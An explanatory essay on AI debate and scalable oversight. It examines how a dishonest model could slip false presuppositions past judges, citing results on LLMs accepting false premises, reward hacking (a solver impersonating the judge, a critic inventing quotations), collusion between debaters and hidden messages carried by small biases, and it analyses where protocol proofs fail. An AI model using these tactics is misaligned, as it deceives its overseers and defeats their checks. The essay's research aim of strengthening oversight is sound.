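In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), the same team, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, also tested how the form of a question affects the result. They wrote 1,104 German questions that presupposed that a politician had taken part in a rival party's conference, for example by asking whether the audience had applauded after a speech that never took place. The questions used seven types of trigger, and each appeared in three versions, one plain, one with a negation and one with a word such as "possibly".

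GPT-4o did much better here, rejecting 84% of the false presuppositions, but Llama-3-8B rejected only 16% and Mistral-7B only 2.4%. GPT-4o's rejection rate varied from 74% to 90% across trigger types, and adding a negation or "possibly" hardly changed it. GPT-4o rejected 94% of presuppositions about unlikely events, such as a politician singing karaoke at the conference, but only 74% of those about likely events, such as the politician giving a speech. It accepted about 2% of the unlikely presuppositions and 18% of the likely ones, and its other replies were unclear.

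The lower figure is more relevant because a complete inspection is one of the most ordinary things to assume about a bridge. Even that figure may be too high, because the researchers chose events they expected people to reject at once. According to Sieker and colleagues, other research has found that presuppositions often persuade people more than direct assertions do.

All three models date from 2024, and Sathyanathan and colleagues finished their tests in January 2026. Newer models may well catch more false assumptions. But reasoning helped only modestly, so being better at mathematics or programming doesn't necessarily make a model much better at challenging what it reads.

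### Why an average is not enough

Almost all the measured rates are far above the break-even point of about 2.4%, beyond which hiding the false claim is riskier for the bridge decomposer than asking about it openly:

| Who answered | Material | Share of false assumptions challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Students (Speckmann and Unkelbach) | Faulty trivia questions | 39% |
| Six reasoning models (Sathyanathan and colleagues) | False claims, all five wordings | 58–74% |
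| GPT-4o (Lachenmaier and colleagues) | Party positions | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B (Lachenmaier and colleagues) | Party positions | 21% |
| Mistral-7B (Lachenmaier and colleagues) | Party positions | 10% |
| GPT-4o (Sieker and colleagues) | Party conferences | 84% |
| Llama-3-8B (Sieker and colleagues) | Party conferences | 16% |
| Mistral-7B (Sieker and colleagues) | Party conferences | 2.4% |

Only Mistral-7B on the conference questions comes close to the break-even point. Taken at face value, the table suggests that putting the same false assumption into every question is a bad strategy for a decomposer. Even if each judge challenged the assumption only 10% of the time, eight judges deciding independently would expose it in more than half of all cases.

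But the failures are probably not independent. GPT-4o accepted the presupposition in 41% of its replies about party positions. If every reply had independently had that same chance of acceptance, GPT-4o would have accepted the presupposition in all three replies to a question about 7% of the time. It did so 31% of the time on questions where it had shown moderate knowledge by getting four or five of the six direct answers right, and even more often where it had shown less knowledge. The model seems to fail consistently on certain questions, so asking it again about the same assumption adds much less protection than the formula for independent judges suggests.

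The rate also varies widely around the average, depending on the particular assumption. In another experiment by Barton and Sanford, the share of people who noticed the same mistake, about burying survivors, ranged from 26% to 93%, depending on whether the crash involved a plane or a bicycle and on how the sentence was arranged.

A researcher who tests judges on *n* false assumptions, with objection rates *a*₁, *a*₂, ..., *a*ₙ, will usually report the average:

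(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + ... + *a*ₙ) / *n*

A decomposer that can choose among those assumptions can use the one that judges challenge least often. Suppose that any one of ten false assumptions would make its argument seem to work, and that judges challenge nine of them 50% of the time and the tenth only 1% of the time. The average rate is 45%, which looks safe. But if the decomposer uses the tenth assumption, eight independent checks have only an 8% chance of exposing it, less than half the 18% chance of exposure if the decomposer had asked about the claim openly.

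A decomposer that training rewards for winning judges' approval would drift towards the tenth assumption without knowing anything about psychology.

An assumption that judges tend to overlook helps the decomposer only if it supports the false conclusion. To make eight inspected cables look like twelve, the bridge decomposer needs judges to accept that somebody inspected the other four, or something that implies it. If judges are good at noticing that claim however it is worded, it won't help the decomposer that they miss other false claims. Safety then depends on the lowest objection rate among the assumptions and wordings that could support the false conclusion, which may be much higher than the lowest rate across all false assumptions.

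None of the published figures estimates that rate. The Moses questions are a little adversarial, since psychologists chose substitutions they expected people to miss, and the conference questions were deliberately easy. Neither set came from a model that had learned, over thousands of attempts, which false assumptions a particular group of judges misses.

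## What an opposing debater can do about the wording

In a debate, an opponent who has read the inspection log can point out a false assumption to the judge, if the rules give her a way to do so. The OpenAI team that ran the human debates of 2019 and 2020 spent much of its time on such rules, because its early debates kept going wrong.

### True claims inside a wrong breakdown

The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Two people who understood the problem argued for different answers before a judge who didn't. The team aimed for 90% correct verdicts in ten minutes because it wanted the honest debater to have a clear and systematic advantage. According to Barnes and colleagues, the early free-form debates were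 unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

One failure the team describes is the closest thing to presupposition smuggling that anyone seems to have observed in a real debate. The dishonest debater would break the problem down in the wrong way, then make claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that breakdown. This worked best when the honest debater spent her turns attacking his case instead of presenting her own, so the team changed the format so that both sides presented their arguments at the same time and then attacked each other's.

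The forty bridge questions also lead from true answers to a false conclusion. But Barnes and colleagues don't say whether the physics debaters relied on presuppositions, or how often a misleading breakdown won. The team worked mostly with its own members and looked for failures it could fix, which was quicker than measuring success rates. In August 2020 it was still seeking outsiders to attack its rules, in a post called *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*. The rules thoughtfully address problems the team saw, but there is little evidence about how well each one works.

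### An iceberg with two meanings

Many of the repairs deal with ambiguity. In one debate about an iceberg floating in a tub, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from the iceberg, it sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Displacement is the volume of water that a floating object pushes aside. His argument had two steps:

1. The iceberg's displacement increases.
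2. If the iceberg's displacement increases, the water spills over.

"The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice plus the air inside it. If it means the ice alone, the first step is true, because the ice pushes aside more water after it sinks. But the second step then fails, because the escaped air no longer takes up space below the surface. If "the iceberg" includes the air, the second step holds but the first is false, since the total displacement doesn't change. The debater could defend whichever meaning suited the step under attack, and a judge who saw only that step wouldn't know the meaning had changed.

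The honest debater could try to explain the trick, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably in so little space. The judge also couldn't rule against anyone who said something ambiguous, because honest debaters inevitably do too.

This kind of clarification does not remove a false presupposition. Even if the bridge debater says he means an inspection of all twelve cables, his forty questions still rest on a false assumption. Clarifying the iceberg argument is enough to show that one of its steps fails, but in the bridge case somebody also has to check the clarified claim against the log.

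### Objecting to what is missing

Under the OpenAI rules, the dishonest debater in the bridge case would have only 250 characters, so he couldn't list forty readings. Instead he would make a few summary claims, such as "In the inspection of all the bridge's cables, every tension reading was within the limit." If his opponent could dispute only individual claims, she would struggle, because every reading in the log was within the limit.

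The rules also let her object to the overall structure of his argument. She might write, "These readings cover eight cables, so they don't show that all twelve are safe." He must then concede or challenge the objection. If he concedes, the objection becomes part of his argument, and the judge reads his conclusion beside an admission that four cables have no readings. If he challenges it, the next round can be about whether she is right, which the judge can settle by counting the cables in the log.

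The opposing debater would be wise not to add weaker objections. When a debater raised several objections, the team let the dishonest side choose which one to pursue, as a deliberately cautious test of the rules. If she also quibbled about the gauge, her dishonest opponent could choose that easier topic.

By the end of 2020, every round also included a fixed question: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" In this meta-debate, the opponent can challenge a false overall impression even when every claim is true. The rules supply the question, so a dishonest debater can't leave it out.

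Barnes and Christiano also had judges compare two answers to a question instead of ruling on whether a statement is true. They give "The King of France is bald" as an example of how hard such a ruling can be. A debater may also answer a sub-question that her opponent wrote. When he asks about cable 3 and answers "yes", she can answer, "Its tension was within the limit, but nobody inspected all the cables." The judge can prefer her answer without deciding whether Russell or Strawson was right about false presuppositions.

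The dishonest debater can still insist in the meta-debate that his readings support the conclusion, because they come from the inspection of all the bridge's cables. This reply again uses the presupposition as the missing premise, and a careless judge might accept it again. The opponent needs a way to make him say explicitly whether he thinks the inspectors examined all twelve cables.

### Questioning a saved copy

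In cross-examination, the system saves a copy of the model each time a debater makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy a question of up to 200 characters and show the judge its answer. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the opponent has attacked since then, so it can't adapt its answer to the attack.

The team first considered making debaters write down in advance all the claims they might need. Barnes told Filan that this was impossible because a debate can go in too many directions. With saved copies, the opponent can ask for only the commitments that matter.

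In the iceberg debate, the opposing debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. In the bridge debate, she asks, "Do you assert that the inspectors examined all twelve cables?"

| Debate | The copy's answer | What the opponent does next |
|---|---|---|
| Iceberg | Only the ice | Argues that the water needn't spill over just because the ice displaces more of it |
| Iceberg | The ice and the air | Argues that the air escapes and doesn't sink lower in the water |
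| Bridge | Yes, all twelve | Disputes the answer and has the judge count the cables in the log |
| Bridge | No, only those in the log | Uses the meta-question to argue that nothing supports the claim about the other four |
| Either | A refusal or a vague reply | Quotes the reply if he later relies on the point |

If the dishonest debater answers "yes", their presupposition becomes an assertion that the judge can check. The opponent's question is almost the same as the second question on the honest decomposer's list, so cross-examination puts the missing sub-question back into the debate.

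If different copies give different answers, the opposing debater can show the judge the contradiction. The rules let a debater ask about ten times and choose which answer to quote. That choice could also hurt honest debaters, because if an honest model misspoke 5% of the time, ten independent attempts would produce at least one bad answer about 40% of the time.

The team could not save a copy of a human debater, as it could with a model, so it devised approximations. In one, a debater who received an unexpected answer could go back to the relevant point and replay the debate from there. In another, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the question.

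Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination helped in several practical cases, but they suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies that no player would want to change. A dishonest debater wants to give answers that his opponent, a copy of the same model, can't predict, but that still match the answers of his own saved copies. The team worried that this could make training unstable.

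### Settling meanings and carrying answers forward

Two of the later rules are less useful against a false presupposition. One introduces a "question-definer", a person who explains what the original question means. The question-definer knows about as much physics as the judge, doesn't see the debate, and answers only questions about the wording of the problem. The team added this role to keep debates from turning into arguments about what the textbook meant.

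In the bridge example, a question-definer could say whether "safety limits" means the legal limit or the stricter design limit. But a definition can't settle whether anyone inspected cable 9, which is a question of fact. The question-definer also clarifies only the original question, while the false assumption is in the sub-questions that the debater wrote.

The other rule, conditioning, says that when one debater writes a series of questions, both debaters must answer each one on the assumption that the question-writer's earlier answers are right. Barnes and Christiano wanted this rule to handle cases where the honest debater knows that two claims can't both be true but doesn't know which is false. She might give each claim a 50% chance by itself. With conditioning, she can give the first a 50% chance and, assuming the first is true, give the second a 0% chance.

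Suppose cross-examination has forced the dishonest debater to state his assumption, so he now claims first that the inspectors examined all twelve cables, and second that every cable they examined was within the limit. The opponent has to judge the second claim as if the first were true. She may have to admit that it is quite likely, since the eight cables in the log all passed and the other four might have passed too. But she can give the first claim a probability close to zero, which shows the judge where the two sides disagree. Conditioning on earlier claims can clarify a dispute about an assumption only after someone has stated it. It can't uncover the assumption, because until then there is no earlier claim to condition on.

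### When the opponent doesn't know what is false

These rules should expose a shared presupposition if the opponent knows it is false. She can object in one short sentence, make the debater commit to a position, and point the judge to a log that settles the matter. This conclusion is inferred from the rules, which nobody has tested on such a case.

She also has a good reason to pursue the point. Under the 2020 rules, a debater gives up a small part of her score to choose where the debate goes next. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can accept this loss, because she will win the points back when she exposes the mistake. A dishonest debater who keeps choosing new topics will keep losing points and never find a mistake in a sound argument.

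The rules help much less if the opponent overlooks the assumption too. Both debaters are copies of one model, so they may overlook the same assumptions. OpenAI's judges were supposed to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, so they could accept any claim that both sides agreed on. If no disputed objection remained, they were also supposed to assume that the other claims had no obvious objection. An honest opponent who answers "yes" about cable 3 without mentioning the opening words could therefore seem to confirm that the inspectors examined every cable. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that their instruction about missing objections was not quite right, since debaters also have tactical reasons to raise or concede a point.

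Even a careful opponent can do little when the false assumptions are split, as in the version of the bridge case where two of 300 assumptions are false and neither debater knows which. If she cross-examines the other debater about each assumption, his copies will consistently say they believe it. Cross-examination can reveal what a debater is hiding, but here he doesn't know where the errors are either.

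Paying a fee to choose the topic doesn't help the opposing debater. If she picks one of the 300 assumptions at random, she has a one in 150 chance of finding a false one, even if the judge can check it perfectly. Paying is worthwhile only if winning is worth more than 150 times the fee. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument would face much the same choice, so making the fee tiny would also encourage pointless challenges.

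Conditioning at least lets her say what she knows. To keep the sums simple, suppose that exactly one of *n* assumptions is false, and that it is equally likely to be any of them. If the first *k* − 1 are true, the probability that the next one is true is

(*n* − *k*) / (*n* − *k* + 1)

With 300 assumptions, this probability starts at 299/300 and falls to zero for the last one, since the last must be false if all the others are true. The product of all 300 probabilities is zero, so her answers correctly imply that the assumptions can't all be true. But a judge who checks one at random will find it true 299 times out of 300. She has described her doubt consistently but can't show the judge an error. The honest debater had the same difficulty with the physics argument trees.

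### What models learn when an opponent objects

When a decomposer works alone, none of these rules apply, so the judge has to notice any missing premise without help. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without an opponent on difficult mathematics problems. One model wrote solutions, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was correct. The judge's verdict was the reward. In the debate version, the model that wrote the solution also acted as a critic and argued against it before the judge decided. Except in one comparison run, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

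Without a critic, the solver learned to win approval for wrong answers. The judge accepted unjustified claims and assumptions, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained comments in which the solver impersonated the judge or a critic.

With a critic, the judge remained good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. More importantly, it stayed near the peak instead of declining. One of the critic's main strategies was to point out steps the solver had skipped or claims it hadn't justified. The bridge argument needs this kind of objection. However, the study didn't test presuppositions, and the judge may be able to work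 out the answer to a mathematics problem independently.

The critic also learned some worse habits. It complained about ambiguities in the problem's wording, such as whether the numbers had to be real, but this seldom won a majority of the judge's eight votes. When its criticism had no length limit, it wrote at great length and won almost every time. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver's accuracy also rose but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious criticism.

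A trained opponent might therefore attack harmless presuppositions as readily as false ones. If she complains that nobody has proved the inspection log exists, the judge should open it and move on, and if she complains that it covers only eight cables, the judge should count them. Both checks are quick, but in a less familiar subject the judge might be unable to tell a serious gap from a quibble. The OpenAI rules offer some protection against invented quotations, because debaters could refer to earlier passages through an interface that guaranteed the text was accurate.

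In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They tolerate a critic that lies because they would keep only the solver's first answer after training. They also warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models are trying to win. Two models that were already misaligned might cooperate to fool the judge. In the bridge case, the opponent could do this by never mentioning the other four cables.

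### Assumptions that don't affect the verdict

An opponent may also ignore a false assumption because correcting it wouldn't help her win. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually reach a correct verdict in several ways. He can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and how to order them, and he can use these choices to influence what the judge believes about something else.

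In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, but he also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. He can select accurate evidence that proves the first point and hints at the second. He could go further by using a presupposition, asking "Did the damage from neglected maintenance weaken cable 5?" when the real cause was a manufacturing fault. The opponent may concentrate on whether cable 5 is weak, since that decides the debate. The judge could then reach the right verdict about safety but form a false belief about the cause, much as Loftus's students later remembered a barn they had never seen.

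Holland and colleagues analyse a mathematical version of this freedom. A debater reports a probability at each step of a long calculation, and an opponent can challenge any report that is too far from the truth. The debater shifts all his reports slightly up or down, depending on the hidden message he wants to convey. Each shift is too small to challenge, and he remains about as likely to win as before. But the information carried by the shifts grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until it reveals the whole message.

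Their partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge a series of reports together. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, but a steady bias doesn't, so averaging 100 reports can reveal a bias about a tenth the size of the smallest one a single report could reveal. In one of their results, an unbiased debater defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose bias is large enough for this test to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work to check the longer series.

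The proof covers only biased numbers, but the remedy can be adapted to the wording in the bridge debate. An opponent who can object to only one sub-question may find it hard to explain why a phrase about "all the bridge's cables" matters when the question is about the tension of cable 3. If the rules let her put all forty questions side by side, she can show that the wording of every one implies a complete inspection and that none is about whether it happened.

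## What the proofs about debate assume about sub-questions

Experiments can show how often judges miss a false assumption, but only in wordings somebody has tried. Mathematical proofs about debate show that an honest debater wins against any dishonest strategy, including tricks nobody has thought of yet. Such a proof would be the best possible answer to presupposition smuggling, if its assumptions hold for questions such as the forty about the bridge.

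### When people fix the procedure in advance

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2023, begins with a procedure written in ordinary language. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. Her procedure is to search for studies, drop those with clear flaws in their methods, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine their results statistically. A model carries out the procedure and predicts what a person would say at each step that needs human judgment, such as deciding whether a flaw is clear.

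The opponent then points to one step in the written record, and the judge checks only that step. The opponent can object that the model predicted a human answer wrongly or that it didn't follow the instructions. The second objection protects the wording of the questions. Suppose the procedure for the bridge says "For each of the twelve cables, find the date of its inspection." If the model instead asks about "the inspection of all the bridge's cables," the opponent can object that it departed from the procedure. Even with this protection, an honest debater does at most slightly more work than it would take to follow the procedure without a debate.

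But people can't always write the procedure. In another version, the researcher only asks whether caffeine helps, and the model supplies a plan with a justification for each step. The fixed instructions are now to check that every step of the plan is clearly correct and then carry it out. The plan can therefore contain a false assumption. For example, the model could propose to "compare every reading from the inspection of all the bridge's cables with its limit". If the judge agrees that this is clearly a correct way to find out whether the bridge is safe, the model can carry out the plan without error, so the opponent has to attack the plan itself.

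Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little of a debate the judge needs to read. They treat the problem as a circuit, a network of simple logical steps called gates, and everyone knows its layout. One debater writes down the output of every gate. The other names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name of the gate, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit with *s* gates, this takes at most

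log₂(*s*) + 3

bits, which is about 23 for a million gates and 33 for a billion. The judge's work therefore hardly grows with the size of the problem.

In this model, someone has already turned the problem into a circuit before the debate starts. The judge always decides whether one gate's output follows from its inputs, so nobody chooses how to word anything. The proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens to the total when some steps are questions about human values.

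Both protocols require a debater to write out the entire argument, which may be far too long. Splitting a short argument into sub-questions and expanding only the disputed one would avoid this, but it brings back the obfuscated arguments problem, because a dishonest debater can choose sub-questions that neither side can answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests a test for this. The opponent makes up a similar question whose answer she secretly knows, for example by multiplying two primes herself, and puts it to a fresh copy of the first debater. If the copy can't answer, that suggests the first debater was bluffing. But for some problems, making up such a question would take an impossible amount of computation. The test also wouldn't help with the bridge, because both debaters can easily answer all forty questions.

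### Putting probabilities on the sub-claims

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, does allow splitting. Alice, the prover, claims an answer, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely it is to be right. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into sub-claims.
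3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims.
4. If these imply a different probability for the claim from the one he gave before, Alice earns a reward in proportion to the difference, provided that she named the right direction. If she named the wrong one, she loses the same amount.
5. She picks a sub-claim for the next round.

In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's new probabilities. The rewards grow each round, so if Alice is honest and catches Bob in a late mistake, she gains more than she lost earlier.

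Bob no longer needs to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. If he knows that one of a thousand sub-claims is false but not which, he can give each a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false. To earn much, Alice has to pick a sub-claim where his probability is badly wrong, but she doesn't know where the flaw is either. She will almost certainly pick a true one, where his probability is off by only a thousandth, so she earns almost nothing.

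This also makes it harder to defend some true claims. If a true claim depends on a thousand sub-claims, a dishonest Bob could doubt each one very slightly and reject the whole. Honest arguments therefore need stability. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most

ρ × ε

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, the chance that one sub-answer is right given the others. The July 2026 version instead uses the probability of each sub-answer on its own. Chen, Li and Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and corrected the error.

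The protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If every argument for a true claim is unstable, Alice can't win with it, and people lose a correct answer. They don't end up accepting a false one. With a debate of *d* rounds of splitting, an honest Alice with a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice might use, some Bob can hold her average payoff to at most

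(the share of claims she gets right) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η

where η is a margin that shrinks as Bob uses more computing power. Developers could therefore look at Alice's average payoff to see whether training has worked. The recipe for finding such a Bob is expensive. Its cost contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split. That is 32,768 for five sub-claims and more than 10^36 for forty, so Alice has to split each claim into only a few parts at a time.

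All this depends on the problem's definition, which requires that correct answers to the sub-claims give the correct answer to the claim. The safety half of the proof relies on this requirement even when a dishonest Alice splits the claim, because one step replaces the combined correct sub-answers with the correct answer to the original claim. That step is valid only if the two always match.

The forty bridge questions violate the condition. Take the false claim that the inspection shows all twelve cables to be within their limits, and suppose there is one round of splitting before the judge answers. All forty answers must be yes, so ρ is 40. Splitting the list into smaller groups would reduce Bob's computation but would not supply the missing premise. Bob knows the claim is false and gives it a probability of 0. Alice says this is too low and lists her questions. Bob expects the judge to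 say yes to every one, so he gives each a probability of 1. His probabilities now imply that the claim is certainly true, and Alice receives the full reward for the round, which is 1/40. An honest Alice defending a true claim against an honest Bob would receive only 1/40², or 1/1,600.

Doubting the questions doesn't help Bob. If he says that exactly one of the forty answers is no and that each is equally likely to be the one, Alice picks one, the judge says yes, and she gets her 1/40 in that round instead. His best option is to give the false claim a probability of 1 from the start, which cuts her reward to 1/1,600. These figures come from the reward rule, not an experiment, but they suggest that training could teach the opponent to endorse a claim it knows is false.

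### Measuring how fragile an argument is

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on what Alice does. In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that works for each individual claim and makes honesty each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. In this protocol, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile or picks one of her sub-claims at random.

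In the earlier example of published papers, a random draw catches a false two-thirds majority at least one time in four, but may catch a false majority of 50 out of 99 only one time in fifty. Both results come from a measure called fractional block sensitivity.

To calculate it, give every sub-answer a weight of zero or more. The weights must meet one condition: if reversing some set of sub-answers would change the conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. The measure, again written ρ, is the smallest total that meets the condition:

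ρ = min (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + ... + *t*_*q*)

Suppose Alice says 66 out of 99 papers support the claim. At least 17 of the 66 have to be wrong before the majority disappears, so a weight of 1/17 for each is enough, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the share stays at two-thirds, the total approaches 4 as the number of papers grows. If she instead says 50 of the 99 support it, reversing any one of them removes the majority, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50.

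Bob draws each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong sub-answers would change the conclusion, so the wrong ones must have a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ. Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing a wrong one, even if he doesn't know which ones are wrong.

The debate can then continue on the sub-claim he drew. After *d* levels, the chance of catching a false claim is at least

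1/ρ^*d*

Suppose there are three levels, with 99 sub-claims in each split and a ρ of 4 every time. Checking everything would mean answering 99³, or 970,299, final questions. A single debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1/64, so 191 independent debates catch it at least 95% of the time. The developers set the maximum ρ. A higher maximum admits more fragile arguments, but checking them takes more debates.

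Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask people questions and read their answers. In the three-level example, a checker must ask at least 52 questions to be right at least 90% of the time, whatever the human answers are. This holds even if it can see the whole tree of sub-claims and an honest opponent helps it. If it asks fewer, there is always some other pattern of human answers that would reverse the conclusion, and the checker would probably not detect it. The result assumes that the final questions are all different, since a thousand copies of one question need only one check.

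This proof also fails for the bridge. Bob's one in ρ chance comes from the weight of Alice's wrong sub-answers. If the judge would say yes to all forty questions, Alice has given no wrong sub-answers, so Bob has none to draw. The formula gives Bob at least a one in forty chance of catching her, but his actual chance is zero. The lower bound on the number of questions doesn't help either, because it is about finding wrong answers.

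### Proving that the right question was asked

Chen and colleagues worry that debate works only if the two models are equally capable and one of them is truthful. Their protocols therefore use a single model, which runs an agreed program and records every question and answer.

Checking an entry in the record means checking both the answer and the question. To check the answer, someone puts the recorded question to the oracle once and compares the oracle's answer with the recorded one. Checking whether the program should have asked that question at that point can take much more work, because the question may be the result of a long calculation and may depend on answers to earlier questions. A checker who repeated all this work would lose the benefit of checking only a sample.

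The model therefore has to prove that it asked the right questions. If none of them depends on an earlier answer, one extra proof is enough to show that the model worked out the sampled questions correctly from the original input. If some do, the model gives a proof for each level of questions in turn. It also has to send a checksum of each level (a short code calculated from the whole level) at the start. Otherwise, it could change earlier answers while proving things about later ones.

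The version described earlier, in which the model commits to its whole record and people check a few random entries, takes less work because it uses cryptography. It protects people only against a model with limited computing power, but it is reasonable to assume that any real model has this limit.

The sample can be small only if the program is robust, meaning its result doesn't change if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. If a program tolerates errors in 5% of its answers, its result can be false only if more than 5% are wrong, and 59 random checks then have a 95% chance of finding an error. When the result depends on every answer being right, as in a program that needs forty yeses, people may have to check them all. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that single-model protocols can't work efficiently for every computation that consults an oracle.

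Of the protocols with proofs, this one checks the questions themselves most closely. If a model changed "the inspection that the log records" to "the inspection of all the bridge's cables", its proof would fail, because the program didn't produce those words. But the proof only compares the questions with the program. If the program begins every question with "In the inspection of all the bridge's cables", the model can prove that it asked all forty loaded questions as instructed. Someone still has to read the program and notice that it never checks whether all the cables were inspected.

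### Right answers that prove the wrong thing

These guarantees protect people against wrong answers to a valid set of questions. In the bridge case, the answers are right and the set of questions is invalid. At least, that is so if the judge reads the question about cable 3 loosely, as a question about the log. If the judge reads it strictly, so that a yes would require a complete inspection, the same list has a different fault:

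| How the judge reads the forty questions | Correct answers | Verdict that the correct answers lead to | Chance that one random check exposes Alice's "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely, as about the log | All yes | The claim is accepted, which is wrong | 0% |
| Strictly, as requiring a complete inspection | All no | The claim is rejected, which is right | 100% |

On the strict reading, presupposing the inspection makes every answer Alice gives wrong, so any question the judge draws will expose her. On the loose reading, checking her answers can't expose her. The proofs therefore work only on the strict reading, even though the questions are worded the same way in both cases.

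The judge's actual answer determines which reading applies in the proofs, because the human oracle defines the correct answer to each final question. If people say yes when asked about cable 3, then yes is correct by definition, and the fault must lie in how Alice broke down the claim.

Li and colleagues guard against this by requiring valid decompositions that people can easily verify. All parties agree beforehand on a rule for combining the sub-answers. The rule may reject a valid decomposition that is hard to verify, as long as it accepts most of the obviously valid ones. For bridge inspections, the rule might accept only lists of questions, in approved wording, about how many cables there are and whether each one was inspected and found to be within its limit, so it would immediately reject the forty questions.

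But somebody has to write such a rule for every kind of claim that might come up, which is close to writing the procedure in advance. Alternatively, a person could read each decomposition as the debate proceeds. In the example with three levels, 191 debates contain up to 573 decompositions, though some will be repeats. Li and colleagues' calculation counts the final questions that people have to answer but leaves out this reading. They require this reading to be easy, which is also an assumption about people, and Ought's judges missed gaps even in arguments with about four steps.

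Prover-estimator debate has the same gap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave two related problems to future work: systematic errors in human answers, and debaters who hide information in their sub-claims.

### Treating accommodation as a human error

Alternatively, the strict reading may be correct, and a judge who says yes about cable 3 has made a mistake. The decomposition would then be valid, and the error would come from the judge making the same mistake forty times. This description requires a model in which people can be wrong, because an oracle that is right by definition can't make mistakes.

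Irving's May 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, sketches a debate protocol that allows for human errors. It assumes that people give wrong answers to at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to defeat her. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that picks out at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the judge answers one of these, Bob may replace the answer with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive that many errors.

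The rule could be a saved copy of Bob, as in cross-examination, that determines for each question whether to overrule the judge. Developers can test the copy on a random sample of questions to make sure that it doesn't overrule too often.

At first this seems to suit the bridge example well. Bob can overrule the judge on all forty questions that presuppose a complete inspection of the bridge with one short instruction. This matters because real debaters can use only rules simple enough to compute. He would be much worse off with split presuppositions, since he doesn't know which assumptions are false and can't describe the affected questions.

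The value of ε depends on whether it is measured over the questions people normally receive or the questions trained debaters end up asking. Suppose ε is 0.1%, measured over normal questions. Bob may then overrule the judge on a thousand questions in every million, which easily covers the forty about the bridge. But he could use the same allowance against an honest Alice. If inspectors really had examined all twelve cables, Bob could still win by overruling the judge on each of her five questions.

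The commenter Wei Dai makes this objection with an example from computer science. In his example, the oracle can determine whether any given program will ever stop running, and the debate is about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all the questions about all programs. Bob can overrule the answer to every one of them and stay within his limit, so Alice can't win even if she is right, unless she can prove her case without the oracle. Dai presents this as an analogy and says he isn't sure how relevant it is. It seems relevant to the bridge, since almost any single subject is a tiny fraction of everything people might be asked.

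Measuring ε against the debaters' own questions is no better, because whether Bob can beat the false claim then depends on what else the debaters discuss, not on whether the questions are misleading. If the debaters argue only about this bridge and Alice always uses the same forty questions, the judge never sees any others, so a limit of 0.1% wouldn't let Bob overrule even one. If they argue about thousands of subjects, the forty are again a tiny share, and Bob can overrule them all.

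Dai also asks how anyone could measure ε without known right answers to compare with. Irving suggests two ways. One is to get better answers to some of the questions, for example by giving a team of experts more time, and see how often the first answers were wrong. The other is to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little. He admits that the second option "isn't amazing", because it sets the limit by what is practical rather than what is safe.

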